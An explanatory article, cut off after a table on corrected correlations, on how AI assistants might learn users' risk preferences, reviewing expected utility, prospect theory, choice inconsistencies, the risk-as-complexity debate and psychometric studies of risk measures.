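# Learning human risk preferences from inconsistent choices and inconsistent statements

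## What is a risk preference, and how would a machine learn one?

A risk preference, or risk attitude, is how a person weighs a safer option against a riskier one, given the possible outcomes and their chances. Economists study risk preferences because they affect how people save, invest and choose occupations. They now matter for AI assistants too, because an assistant takes risks on behalf of the person it acts for. An assistant that books flights, for example, may have to choose between a tight connection and a long layover. With the tight connection, the traveler usually arrives early but sometimes misses the second flight and loses most of a day. With the long layover, the traveler arrives late, but rarely very late. The assistant can look up how often travelers miss the connection, but not how much of that risk this traveler would accept.

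Assistants like this are already in use. On the travel service Mindtrip, people can search for, choose and pay for flights inside a chat (Skift, *Mindtrip Launches Sabre’s Agentic Flight Booking With In-Chat Checkout*). United (2026) announced in November that it would keep unauthorized third-party assistants out of its booking channels, partly because they might make "unintended purchases". An assistant can make such a purchase by following an incomplete instruction literally. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveler who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets an extremely long layover on a ticket that may be nonrefundable.

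### Lotteries, utility and certainty equivalents

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) puts numbers on the layover choice. The long layover means a 40% chance of 14 hours' travel and a 60% chance of 16 hours. The short one means a 40% chance of 8 hours and a 60% chance of 20. Decision theorists call each option a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveler who cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer either. Most travelers probably would prefer one, and which one depends on their attitude to risk.

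The standard theory of such choices is expected utility. It gives each outcome $x_i$ a utility $u(x_i)$, a number for how good that outcome is for the person, and weights it by its probability $p_i$:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

According to the theory, a chooser ranks lotteries by this sum and takes the one with the highest.

Suppose a person whose utility is the square root of money is offered a lottery with an even chance of paying $100 or nothing. Its expected value is $50. The utility of $100 is 10 and the utility of nothing is 0, so the lottery's expected utility is 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so the person finds it exactly as good as the lottery, and $25 is the lottery's certainty equivalent. The person would give up to $25 of expected value to avoid the uncertainty.

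A person is risk averse if the certainty equivalent is below the expected value, risk neutral if the two are equal, and risk seeking if the certainty equivalent is higher. Square-root utility produces risk aversion because the curve flattens as the amount of money grows. The first $25 adds as much utility as the next $75, so a large prize must be fairly likely to make up for the chance of ending with nothing.

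People differ in how strongly their curve bends, and economists often describe the bend with a single number. The usual formula is called constant relative risk aversion:

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r} \quad \text{for } x>0,\ r \neq 1$$

(At $r=1$, the natural logarithm takes its place.) The parameter $r$ measures risk aversion: it is zero for a risk-neutral person, positive for a risk-averse one, and negative for a risk seeker. Square-root utility is the case $r=0.5$. For the same $100 lottery, the certainty equivalent is about $63 at $r=-0.5$, $37 at $r=0.3$, and $10 at $r=0.7$. "Relative" means that only proportions matter. The model assumes that if every prize is multiplied by ten, the certainty equivalent also grows tenfold and the person's choices stay the same, but this strong assumption turns out to be false.

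People disagree about whether a curve like this captures an attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two people, Nate and Kate, who each value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a dull one, and who each have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate tries for the fashionable restaurant, and Kate books the dull one. If "twice as much" means something apart from how they gamble, then Kate isn't maximizing expected utility, and her risk attitude is a fact about her separate from her utilities. Economists would usually infer the utilities from the choices instead, in which case Kate just has a different curve from Nate. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that this reading is possible but do not favor it. The economists' reading is the one that makes $r$ measurable, although people also make combinations of choices that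 no utility curve can fit.

### How experimenters measure it

To measure $r$, an experimenter needs choices that people with different values of $r$ would make differently. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, designed a list of ten such choices, which many economists have used since. In every row, option A pays $2.00 or $1.60 and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of getting each option's higher prize is 1 in 10 in the first row, 2 in 10 in the second, and so on until it is certain in the tenth. The subject picks A or B in each row, and then the experimenter draws one row at random and plays the chosen option for real money.

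In row four, A is worth 16 cents more than B on average. In row five, B is worth 18 cents more than A. So a risk-neutral person chooses A in the first four rows and B from row five on. The person with square-root utility switches later. In row six, A has an expected utility of $0.6\sqrt{2.00}+0.4\sqrt{1.60}\approx 1.35$ and B has $0.6\sqrt{3.85}+0.4\sqrt{0.10}\approx 1.30$, so this person still chooses A. In row seven, B has the higher expected utility, 1.47 to 1.37, so this person makes six safe choices before switching to B.

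Holt and Laury worked out the range of $r$ that goes with each number of safe choices, and counted how many of their subjects fell into each:

| Safe (A) choices | Range of r | Subjects, prizes as above | Subjects, prizes 20 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 19% |
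| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | 1% | 6% |

About two thirds of subjects were risk averse even with less than four dollars at stake. (Holt and Laury's label for the last class is "stay in bed".)

The number of safe choices measures $r$ only coarsely. Someone who makes six safe choices has an $r$ between 0.41 and 0.68, so under the same formula their certainty equivalent for the $100 lottery could be anywhere from about $11 to about $31. The first time they saw the list, 28 of 212 subjects went back from B to A at least once, which fits no value of $r$. Holt and Laury treated these reversals as errors around a switching point and still counted the safe choices, which seems reasonable because excluding those subjects changed the results very little.

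The last column is a bigger problem for the formula because it differs from the column before it, and under constant relative risk aversion the two should match. Subjects made 5.2 safe choices on average with the small prizes and 6.0 with prizes twenty times larger, all paid in cash. In smaller groups of 18 or 19 people, the average reached 6.8 with prizes fifty times larger and 7.2 with prizes ninety times larger. Subjects always saw the small prizes first, so practice might have contributed to the rise, but the average in the main sessions fell back to 5.3 when Holt and Laury repeated the small prizes at the end. An assistant that learned $r$ from its user's small purchases would probably take too many risks with the large ones.

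IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences* describes a simpler list, in which the subject chooses between a 50% chance of $100 and a sure amount that rises from $10 to $20, $30, $40 and so on. The point where the subject switches to the sure amount gives the certainty equivalent directly. The square-root person would choose the lottery over $20 but take a sure $30. Csermely and Rabas (2017), in *How to reveal people's preferences*, count roughly twenty alternatives to Holt and Laury's method. Many are meant to measure the same parameter, but the results differ significantly depending on the method.

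### What a learning system can use

Few people will fill in a ten-row list before booking a flight. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence an assistant could get instead, and the learning method usually used with each.

An assistant might have a record of the user's behavior, such as past bookings, how early they got to the airport and how many flights they missed. Imitation learning uses such records, and its simplest form copies what the person did. Another form, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward function the person pursues, which scores how good each outcome is for them. The system can then apply that function to situations the person never faced. Past bookings are useful data because they are the same sort of decision the assistant will make, but the record often leaves out the options the user turned down. Someone who booked a long layover may be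 cautious, may never have seen a shorter one, or may have found that the shorter one cost $300 more.

Comparisons between options fill that gap, because the system knows exactly what it showed. The user picks or rates options, and preference modeling fits a reward function that predicts the answers. Developers already use this method widely to train language models on human feedback. Holt and Laury's list provides data of this kind, and Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest a version for a travel assistant that varies the risk of delay until the user switches from the long layover to the short one. But users don't have to fly the itineraries they choose in a calibration quiz. When Holt and Laury made the prizes twenty times larger, subjects made an average of 4.9 safe choices if the prizes were imaginary and 6.0 if they were real. A user's answers to hypothetical questions may well make them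 look more willing to take risks than they are.

A machine can also learn from statements in words, which a language model can take directly as a prompt. The user might rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, as in a question that large household surveys use, or write an instruction. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) has a language model choose among options from a written description of what the user wants. One sample prompt, for a weekend in New York, includes the line that direct flights "are highly preferred". In a test conversation in *UserBench* (2025), the assistant asks whether the traveler would accept a longer journey with a longer layover to save money. Statements are easy to collect and can cover things that no past booking would show, but they are vague about how much risk the user would accept. For example, "highly preferred" doesn't specify how large a chance of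 a missed connection the traveler would accept to save two hours.

These kinds of evidence overlap (rating an option is also a form of behavior), and a real assistant would likely mix them. Mixing would be easy if they all implied the same preferences, but in Ellis and Huang's experiment, a language model predicted people's later choices with different accuracy depending on whether it had seen their past choices or their written instructions.

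### What the system should aim at

The choice of data is separate from the choice of target. Suppose a traveler tells her assistant never to risk a missed connection, but has booked tight connections on nearly every trip for two years. The assistant could follow her stated preference, which is what she says she wants, or her revealed preference, which is the one that best explains her choices. Or it could try to work out what would best serve her deeper values. Perhaps what matters most to her is being home before her children are asleep, and neither her instruction nor her habit serves that very well. Clatterbuck and colleagues call this last kind deep preferences. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes a similar idea, informed preferences, which are what the person would want if they were rational and informed.

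When developers pick a learning method, they sometimes also choose which kind of preference to learn, without saying so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning aims at revealed preferences, while methods that try to remove cognitive biases from the data are closer to aiming at informed preferences.

Revealed preferences can mislead because a choice can come from a mistake. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) discusses workers who put all their retirement savings into their employer's stock. From the choice alone, such a worker looks very tolerant of risk. But in surveys, workers on average rated their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified mutual fund, so the worker may be quite cautious and simply wrong about the stock. An assistant that copied the choice would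 copy the error. Stated preferences avoid this problem, and a user may sincerely want the assistant to follow her stated preferences over her choices. But people can be wrong about what they prefer, and they may never have thought about the trade-off they are describing.

The remaining candidate, a person's deeper values, sounds like the right target but is the hardest to observe. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, so preferences are useful evidence about values but should not be the target. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that where deep preferences depart from what a user says and does, developers should impose constraints that don't come from the user's data. Beshears and colleagues are more hopeful about the data. They describe six ways to infer a person's actual interests from behavior, such as looking at what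 people choose when they have to make an active decision, but consider none of them ideal.

Even if we agreed on what a machine should learn, we wouldn't know which evidence about a person's risk preference, if any, is correct. IZA World of Labor's review reports that surveys and paid tasks give different results for the same people, with low correlations between them, and that very few studies have tested which measure is better.

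## Do people's choices among gambles follow one consistent rule?

People's choices among gambles contradict one another, and some of the contradictions are regular enough to predict. A developer who distrusts surveys therefore can't avoid inconsistency by building an assistant that learns only from choices. Researchers still disagree about how much the contradictions reflect attitudes to risk and how much they reflect error.

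### Two answers that no utility function allows

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, gave 95 people the two problems below. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, and 3,000 pounds was about a month's income for a typical family. The choices were hypothetical.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First problem | 3,000 for sure (80% chose it) | 80% chance of 4,000 (20%) |
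| Second problem | 25% chance of 3,000 (35%) | 20% chance of 4,000 (65%) |

At least 45% of these people must have given both popular answers, taking the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance of 4,000. Expected utility theory rules that combination out. With $u(0)=0$, the two answers imply:

$$\text{First: } u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$$

$$\text{Second: } 0.25\,u(3000) < 0.2\,u(4000), \text{ so } u(3000) < 0.8\,u(4000)$$

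The proof shows that no choice of $u$, whatever its shape, can make both answers fit the theory. Under constant relative risk aversion, for example, the first answer implies a parameter $r$ above 0.22 and the second implies an $r$ below 0.22.

Dividing both chances of winning by four turns the first problem into the second, which is why economists call this the common-ratio effect. The second problem can also be seen as a game with two stages. Three times in four, the game ends at once and pays nothing. Otherwise the player faces the first problem. Many people who would want the sure 3,000 at the second stage plan on the gamble beforehand, for no obvious reason.

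The economist Maurice Allais had described a related contradiction in 1953, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, tested a version of it on 156 money managers. The payoffs depended on how far the Dow Jones index moved by the next day:

| | Below 30 points | 30 to 35 points | Above 35 points | Share choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem I, safer | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
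| Problem I, riskier | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Problem II, safer | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Problem II, riskier | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

Within each problem, both options pay the same if the index moves less than 30 points. That outcome adds the same amount to both expected utilities, so changing it from $25,000 to nothing shouldn't change anyone's choice. Yet 53% of the managers took the safer option in Problem I and the riskier one in Problem II. In both pairs of problems, people gave up a better average payoff when one option was certain, but not when both were risky. An assistant that estimated $r$ only from choices with a certain option would therefore tend to be too cautious in choices without one.

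### Cumulative prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation changes expected utility in two ways. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of valuing their total wealth. They also multiply those values by decision weights, which differ from the probabilities. The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, uses this value function:

$$v(x)=x^{\alpha}\ \text{ for a gain of } x,\qquad v(-y)=-\lambda\,y^{\beta}\ \text{ for a loss of } y$$

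and this weighting function for gains:

$$w^{+}(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The function for losses, $w^{-}$, has the same form with $\delta$ in place of $\gamma$. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters for each of 25 graduate students, and the medians were $\alpha=\beta=0.88$, $\lambda=2.25$, $\gamma=0.61$ and $\delta=0.69$.

A lottery with one prize is worth $w(p)v(x)$. If a lottery has several prizes, the theory ranks them and, for each one, transforms the chance of winning at least that much. For example, in a lottery with a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, the $150 gets a weight of $w^{+}(0.25)=0.29$. The chance of winning at least $50 is 1, so the $50 gets the remaining 0.71. The 1979 version transformed each probability separately, which could imply that a person prefers a lottery that is worse in every respect. Ranking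 the prizes first avoids this problem.

The weighting function is steep near 0 and near 1 and flatter in between. It gives a 5% chance of a gain a weight of 0.13 and a 95% chance a weight of 0.79. It also accounts for the common-ratio effect. Cutting the chance of winning from 100% to 80% lowers the decision weight by 39%, but cutting it by the same proportion from 25% to 20% lowers the weight by only 10%. Prelec observes in *The Probability Weighting Function* that a given ratio between two probabilities matters less when both are small. With $\alpha=0.88$, the value of 3,000 is 0.78 times the value of 4,000. If the value of 4,000 is set to 1, the sure 3,000 in the first problem is worth 0.78 and the gamble is worth 0.61, so the function predicts that people choose the sure 3,000. In the second problem, the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.23 and the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.26, so it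 predicts that they choose the chance of 4,000.

The same parameters produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. The certainty equivalent $c$ of a lottery with one prize satisfies $v(c)=w(p)v(x)$, which gives $c=x\,w(p)^{1/0.88}$. For losses, $\lambda$ appears on both sides of the first equation and cancels. The table compares the values from this formula with the median answers in the experiment.

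| Lottery | Expected value | Certainty equivalent, formula | Certainty equivalent, median subject | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 | Risk averse |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 | Risk seeking |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 | Risk seeking |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | Risk averse |

By itself, the curve of the value function would make people risk averse for all gains and risk seeking for all losses. But people overweight small probabilities, and with these parameters, the overweighting is enough to reverse both attitudes when the probability is below about 25%. So the same person can buy both a lottery ticket and insurance, which is hard to explain with a single curve that bends one way.

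Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern. But students who were more cautious than others about likely gains were hardly more cautious about unlikely losses (average correlation 0.05). Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion, at least in this small group. A single number for a user's caution could therefore mislead an assistant even when only money is at stake.

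The parameter $\lambda$ measures loss aversion, which matters when a lottery mixes gains and losses. To accept a 50% chance of losing $100, the median student wanted a 50% chance of gaining about $202, but the five published median parameters together imply a gain of about $274. Medians calculated separately for each parameter need not together describe any actual person, though researchers use them as a stand-in for one. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the 1992 values to simulate people teaching a robot.

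### Choosing, pricing and answering again

People can also rank two lotteries one way when they choose between them and the other way when they price them. Lichtenstein and Slovic described these preference reversals in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). Their subjects chose between a likely modest win and an unlikely large one, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 subjects, 127 asked a higher price for the unlikely win every time they had chosen the likely one.

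The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit this result in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). One pair of bets offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. Their average payoffs were almost the same, at $3.86 and $3.85. When subjects earned a flat fee, they put a higher price on the less likely win in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the likelier one. When their answers affected their earnings, the figure rose to 70%. Reversals in the opposite direction were much rarer, so random error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

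Cumulative prospect theory doesn't explain this either, at least if the reference point stays fixed. It gives each lottery one value, so the lottery a person chooses should also be the one they price higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the chance of winning it. An assistant might get the same inconsistency if it asked a user which of two fares they preferred and later asked how much each was worth to them.

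People can give different answers even to the same question. In *Stochastic Choice and Repetitions* (2017), Agranov and Ortoleva asked some questions three times in a row and told subjects in advance that they would. About 71% of subjects changed their answer at least once. Almost all the changes came on questions where neither lottery was clearly better, and some subjects paid a small fee to have a coin flip determine their choice. Forgetfulness and inattention therefore can't account for all the changes.

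Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested whether people who mix their answers between two lotteries prefer a mixture of the two to either one. Expected utility theory rules out that preference, and fewer than 15% of the observations were consistent with the preference. Adeney also considers noise and people's uncertainty about their own preferences as explanations.

People change their minds more often about some lotteries than others. In *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, Enke and Graeber (2026) looked at 948 problems in which people chose five times in a row between a sure amount and a two-outcome lottery. Depending on the problem, roughly 30% to 60% of people changed their answer at least once. This share rose with the variance of the lottery (a correlation of 0.53) and was higher when the chance of the better outcome was far from both 0 and 1. A learner that assumes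 all answers are equally noisy would therefore give some answers too much weight.

### How well the findings have held up

According to IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), nobody directly replicated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study for four decades, although many researchers tested its ideas in other ways. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri and colleagues put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the amounts converted to current local money. They found that 94% of the items replicated, though some effects were smaller. This is strong evidence that people still answer those questions as the 1979 study reported, but weaker evidence about why, because reusing the original questions also repeats any peculiarities in them.

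Later evidence also supports loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average $\lambda$ of 1.96. This is somewhat below the 1992 median, but a loss still counts about twice as much as an equal gain.

Peterson and colleagues compared theories on a far larger range of questions in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making* (2021), with a dataset of more than 10,000 choice problems that Enke and Graeber later reanalyzed. Prospect theory predicted the choices better than expected utility did, but it still isn't the one rule that people follow. It values each lottery separately, and the best predictions came from models in which a person's treatment of one lottery depends on the other.

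The common-ratio effect is less dependable than the replication suggests. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2023), in *How Common Is the Common-Ratio Effect?*, reexamined 143 experimental designs from 39 articles. The effect was more likely when the prizes were large and hypothetical, and when experimenters divided the probabilities by a larger number. Kahneman and Tversky's problem used such a prize, an imaginary month's income. Other combinations of prizes and probabilities can produce the reverse effect, in which people become more cautious when the probabilities shrink. Ellis and Huang's lottery questions tested for both effects.

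Random error can also create the effect in people who have no such preference. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the options become harder to tell apart. A common model of error assumes that the odds of choosing the better option grow exponentially with that difference. Under this model, if 80% choose the safer option at first, about 59% should choose it after the division, with no change in anyone's preferences. Kahneman and Tversky's figure fell further, to 35%. Error could explain that too, but only with an extra assumption, such as that the minority who liked the gamble liked it very strongly.

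McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this problem in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* by asking 900 people for the amount that would make two options equally good, at both the original and the reduced chances. People may state amounts that are too high or too low, but these errors should roughly cancel in the average. The researchers found no systematic common-ratio preference, although the same people showed the effect when making choices.

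Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, also found the effect in choices. Their subjects took the safer option 74% of the time when it was certain and about 59% of the time when both options' chances were cut to a fifth. The difference was largest when the riskier option had a high chance of paying and nearly vanished when it had a low one. By the same rough calculation, error alone would reduce 74% to about 55%, so it could account for the average drop without any violation of expected utility. A learner that fitted a weighting function to such choices without a good model of error could mistake noise for a preference.

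### Is the pattern about risk at all?

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, raised a more basic objection. His subjects valued lotteries described as 100 boxes of money, from which the experimenter would open one at random and pay the contents. They also valued "deterministic mirrors", which show the same boxes but pay the average of all 100. For example, 90 boxes with $25 and 10 empty ones form a lottery with a 90% chance of $25, while the mirror pays $22.50. A mirror contains no risk, so valuing it at anything other than its average is a mistake.

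On average, Oprea's subjects made the mistakes that the fourfold pattern predicts. They undervalued mirrors of likely gains, overvalued mirrors of unlikely gains, and did the opposite with losses. Across tasks, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns more strongly in one setting usually did so in the other (a correlation of 0.62), and only 14% of subjects showed them for lotteries but not for mirrors. Oprea concluded that the patterns arise largely because it is hard to work out what a lottery is worth, and that they reveal little about how much risk people want. If so, a system that fitted $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to a user's choices would partly measure how the user handles a hard calculation.

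In another result relevant to preference reversals, Oprea found that replacing lists of choices with a different procedure for eliciting values changed people's answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalyzed Oprea's data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the subjects made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median subject valued mirrors correctly and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that about 21% of Oprea's subjects gave at least one incoherent pair of valuations, such as a higher value for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

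Simonsohn also points out that careless answers can produce the pattern prospect theory predicts. On a list of prices from $0 to $25, most of the wrong answers for a $2.50 mirror are too high, and most of the wrong answers for a $22.50 mirror are too low. Someone clicking at random would therefore seem to overweight small chances and underweight large ones. People who click carelessly for mirrors probably do so for lotteries too, which could produce the correlation between their answers to the two.

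In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that his critics' result depends on using the median. Among subjects with no comprehension errors, the average valuation of mirrors still departed from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory, in every task that tested the pattern. About 75% of these subjects' valuation errors went in that direction. He added that the comprehension questions were meant to train subjects, and that errors fell sharply as subjects received feedback.

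Both sides can be right about the numbers, because most subjects who understood the task could value a mirror correctly, and a minority made errors that tended to go in the same direction. But careless answers on a list with fixed ends distort the average more than any other statistic, so Oprea's reply doesn't rule out Simonsohn's explanation.

Part of the dispute is about what prospect theory was meant to show. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that the patterns can arise without risk and argues that this supports the theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived it partly from general principles of perception, and they called some of its consequences unacceptable by rational standards. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea also says he isn't rejecting prospect theory as a description of behavior. On that reading, the disagreement is mainly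 about whether the patterns show what people want.

Tests with simpler questions have given conflicting results. Oprea cites a follow-up by Vieider in which people made nearly the same choices between mirrors as between lotteries, while Simonsohn reports an experiment by Wu that found large differences.

Bernheim and colleagues' 2026 study, which involved more than 4,000 people across several experiments, goes furthest toward explaining why results might differ. Subjects showed versions of small-stakes risk aversion and the common-ratio effect in riskless tasks. In one condition, they first had to fill in what each colored ticket would pay and how likely they were to draw it. In another experiment, they saw a reminder in a red box that the task involved no risk. Both changes greatly weakened the patterns in riskless tasks, but the patterns in risky tasks remained. Bernheim and colleagues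 conclude that riskless choices resembled risky ones mainly because people mistook riskless tasks for risky ones.

This is good evidence against concluding that the common-ratio effect is a calculation error just because it also appears without risk. But these tasks involved only gains, so we can't tell from them whether the same is true of loss aversion or the half of the fourfold pattern that concerns losses. They also don't show that the risky choices were free of mistakes. Enke and Graeber consider that question open and suggest that people may be acting on imperfect information about which option is best for them.

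Theorists have meanwhile begun to build complexity into expected utility itself. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) values a lottery $p$ as

$$V(p)=\mathbb{E}_p[u]-k\,C(p)$$

where $C(p)$ measures how complex the lottery is and $k$ how much the person dislikes complexity. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026), from November, derives complexity costs from axioms about choice. If a sure amount counts as simpler than a lottery, a person with a positive $k$ could turn down a lottery for a slightly smaller sure amount even if their $u$ were a straight line. A learner that left out the complexity term would record that person as risk averse.

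## Does the same person take similar risks in money, health and travel?

People take similar risks across these areas to some extent. People who say they take risks with money tend to say they take risks with their health too, and employees who choose generous insurance of one kind tend to choose generous insurance of other kinds. But if an assistant measured a user's caution in two ways, the results would often barely agree, even if both measures were about money.

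Differences between elicitation methods are a separate problem from differences between domains. Two methods can give different results for a person whose attitude to risk is the same everywhere, and a person can also really be bolder with savings than with health. The differences between methods have to be addressed first, because a method that can't measure caution about money can't show whether the same person is also cautious about health or travel.

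### Thirty-nine measures of the same people

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36, in day-long sessions in Basel or Berlin. Twenty-two were self-reports, such as whether the person generally takes risks or how likely they would be to go white-water rafting at high water. Nine came from behavioral tasks, nearly all paid, including choices between lotteries and a game in which people pumped up a simulated balloon. The other eight recorded real-life risky activities, such as smoking, drug use and gambling.

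The table shows the average correlation between two measures of each type, adjusted for age, sex and city. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rank people in exactly the same order, and 0 would mean that one doesn't help predict the other.

| | Self-reports | Behavioral tasks | Risky activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Behavioral tasks | | 0.08 | 0.03 |
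| Risky activities | | | 0.18 |

People's results on the behavioral tasks were barely related to their self-reports, and only slightly more related to one another. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages looked almost as they would if the ranks had been random. Pedroni and colleagues compared six elicitation methods in 2017 and called such disagreement the risk elicitation puzzle. The disagreement persisted when they allowed for measurement error and people's skill with numbers.

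Frey and colleagues then looked for a general factor, meaning a single number for each person that accounts for what many different measures have in common. The idea comes from research on intelligence. People who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on spatial ones, and psychologists summarize the overlap as general intelligence. Nobody observes such a factor directly. A statistical model estimates it from the correlations, and the model in this study has roughly this form:

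$$x_{ij}=a_jR_i+\sum_k b_{jk}F_{ik}+e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on measure $j$, and $R_i$ is that person's general risk preference. The $F_{ik}$ are seven narrower factors that only some measures share, such as financial or recreational risk taking, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. The number $a_j$ is how strongly measure $j$ depends on $R_i$. If risk taking in different areas had nothing in common, every $a_j$ would be close to zero.

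Many of the self-reports and risky activities depended on $R$, but the behavioral tasks depended on it little or not at all. $R$ and the narrower factors together explained 31% of the variance in the scores, and $R$ alone explained about 19%. Similar models in intelligence research explain about 50%. With a stricter rule for including measures, only 13 of the 39 remained, and none was a behavioral task.

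Six months later, 109 of the participants took the whole battery again. The average correlation between the two sessions was 0.68 for self-reports, 0.65 for risky activities and 0.46 for behavioral tasks. It was 0.85 for $R$, above the benchmark of 0.8 given in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025).

So $R$ is a stable fact about how people describe themselves, but it's less clear that it is a risk preference. All the measures that depended on it came from questionnaires, so it may partly reflect people's self-image or how they use rating scales. The self-reports also came one after another in the session, which can make answers look more alike. Frey and colleagues reply that the behavioral tasks were also given together and still didn't agree. They also point to research on impulsivity, where people's self-descriptions correlate at about 0.5 with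 descriptions by others who know them, compared with about 0.1 for behavioral tasks. That makes pure self-delusion unlikely, though impulsivity isn't the same as risk preference.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

If people answer the same question differently on two days, their answers can't correlate perfectly with any other measure. If half of the variance in each of two measures is random error, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3. Some of the low correlations from Basel and Berlin could therefore come from noisy measures of a single attitude.

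Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, tested this on 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people in two online sessions in 2020. They used four paid methods. Three were different kinds of ten-row list, one of them like Holt and Laury's. In the fourth, people divided €75 between a sure early payment and a later one that might not arrive. Participants also rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to take risks in general, with their finances, in their career and with their health. The researchers asked each of these rating questions twice and used two versions of every paid method except one of the lists.

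The repeated measurements make it possible to correct for error. Suppose a person's true attitude is $x$, and two measurements of it are $x_1=x+e_1$ and $x_2=x+e_2$, where the errors have nothing to do with each other or with anything else. Suppose also that some outcome $y$, such as how much the person invests, rises by $\beta$ for each unit of $x$. An ordinary regression of $y$ on the first measurement gives

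$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)}=\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(e_1)}$$

This is too small, because the error adds to the denominator but not to the numerator. But the two measurements vary together only through the true attitude, so $\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{Var}(x)$. Putting that in the denominator removes the error:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,x_1)}=\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=\beta$$

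Economists say that $x_2$ serves as an instrument for $x_1$. The method then swaps the two measurements and combines both estimates, so that it doesn't waste data. To correct the correlation between two noisy measures, it uses both versions of each. The correction had these effects:

| Pair of measures | Raw correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of paid list | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.60 to 0.88 |
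| A paid list and the €75 task | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.30 to 0.39 |
| Two self-report questions | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| A paid method and a self-report question | 0.07 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

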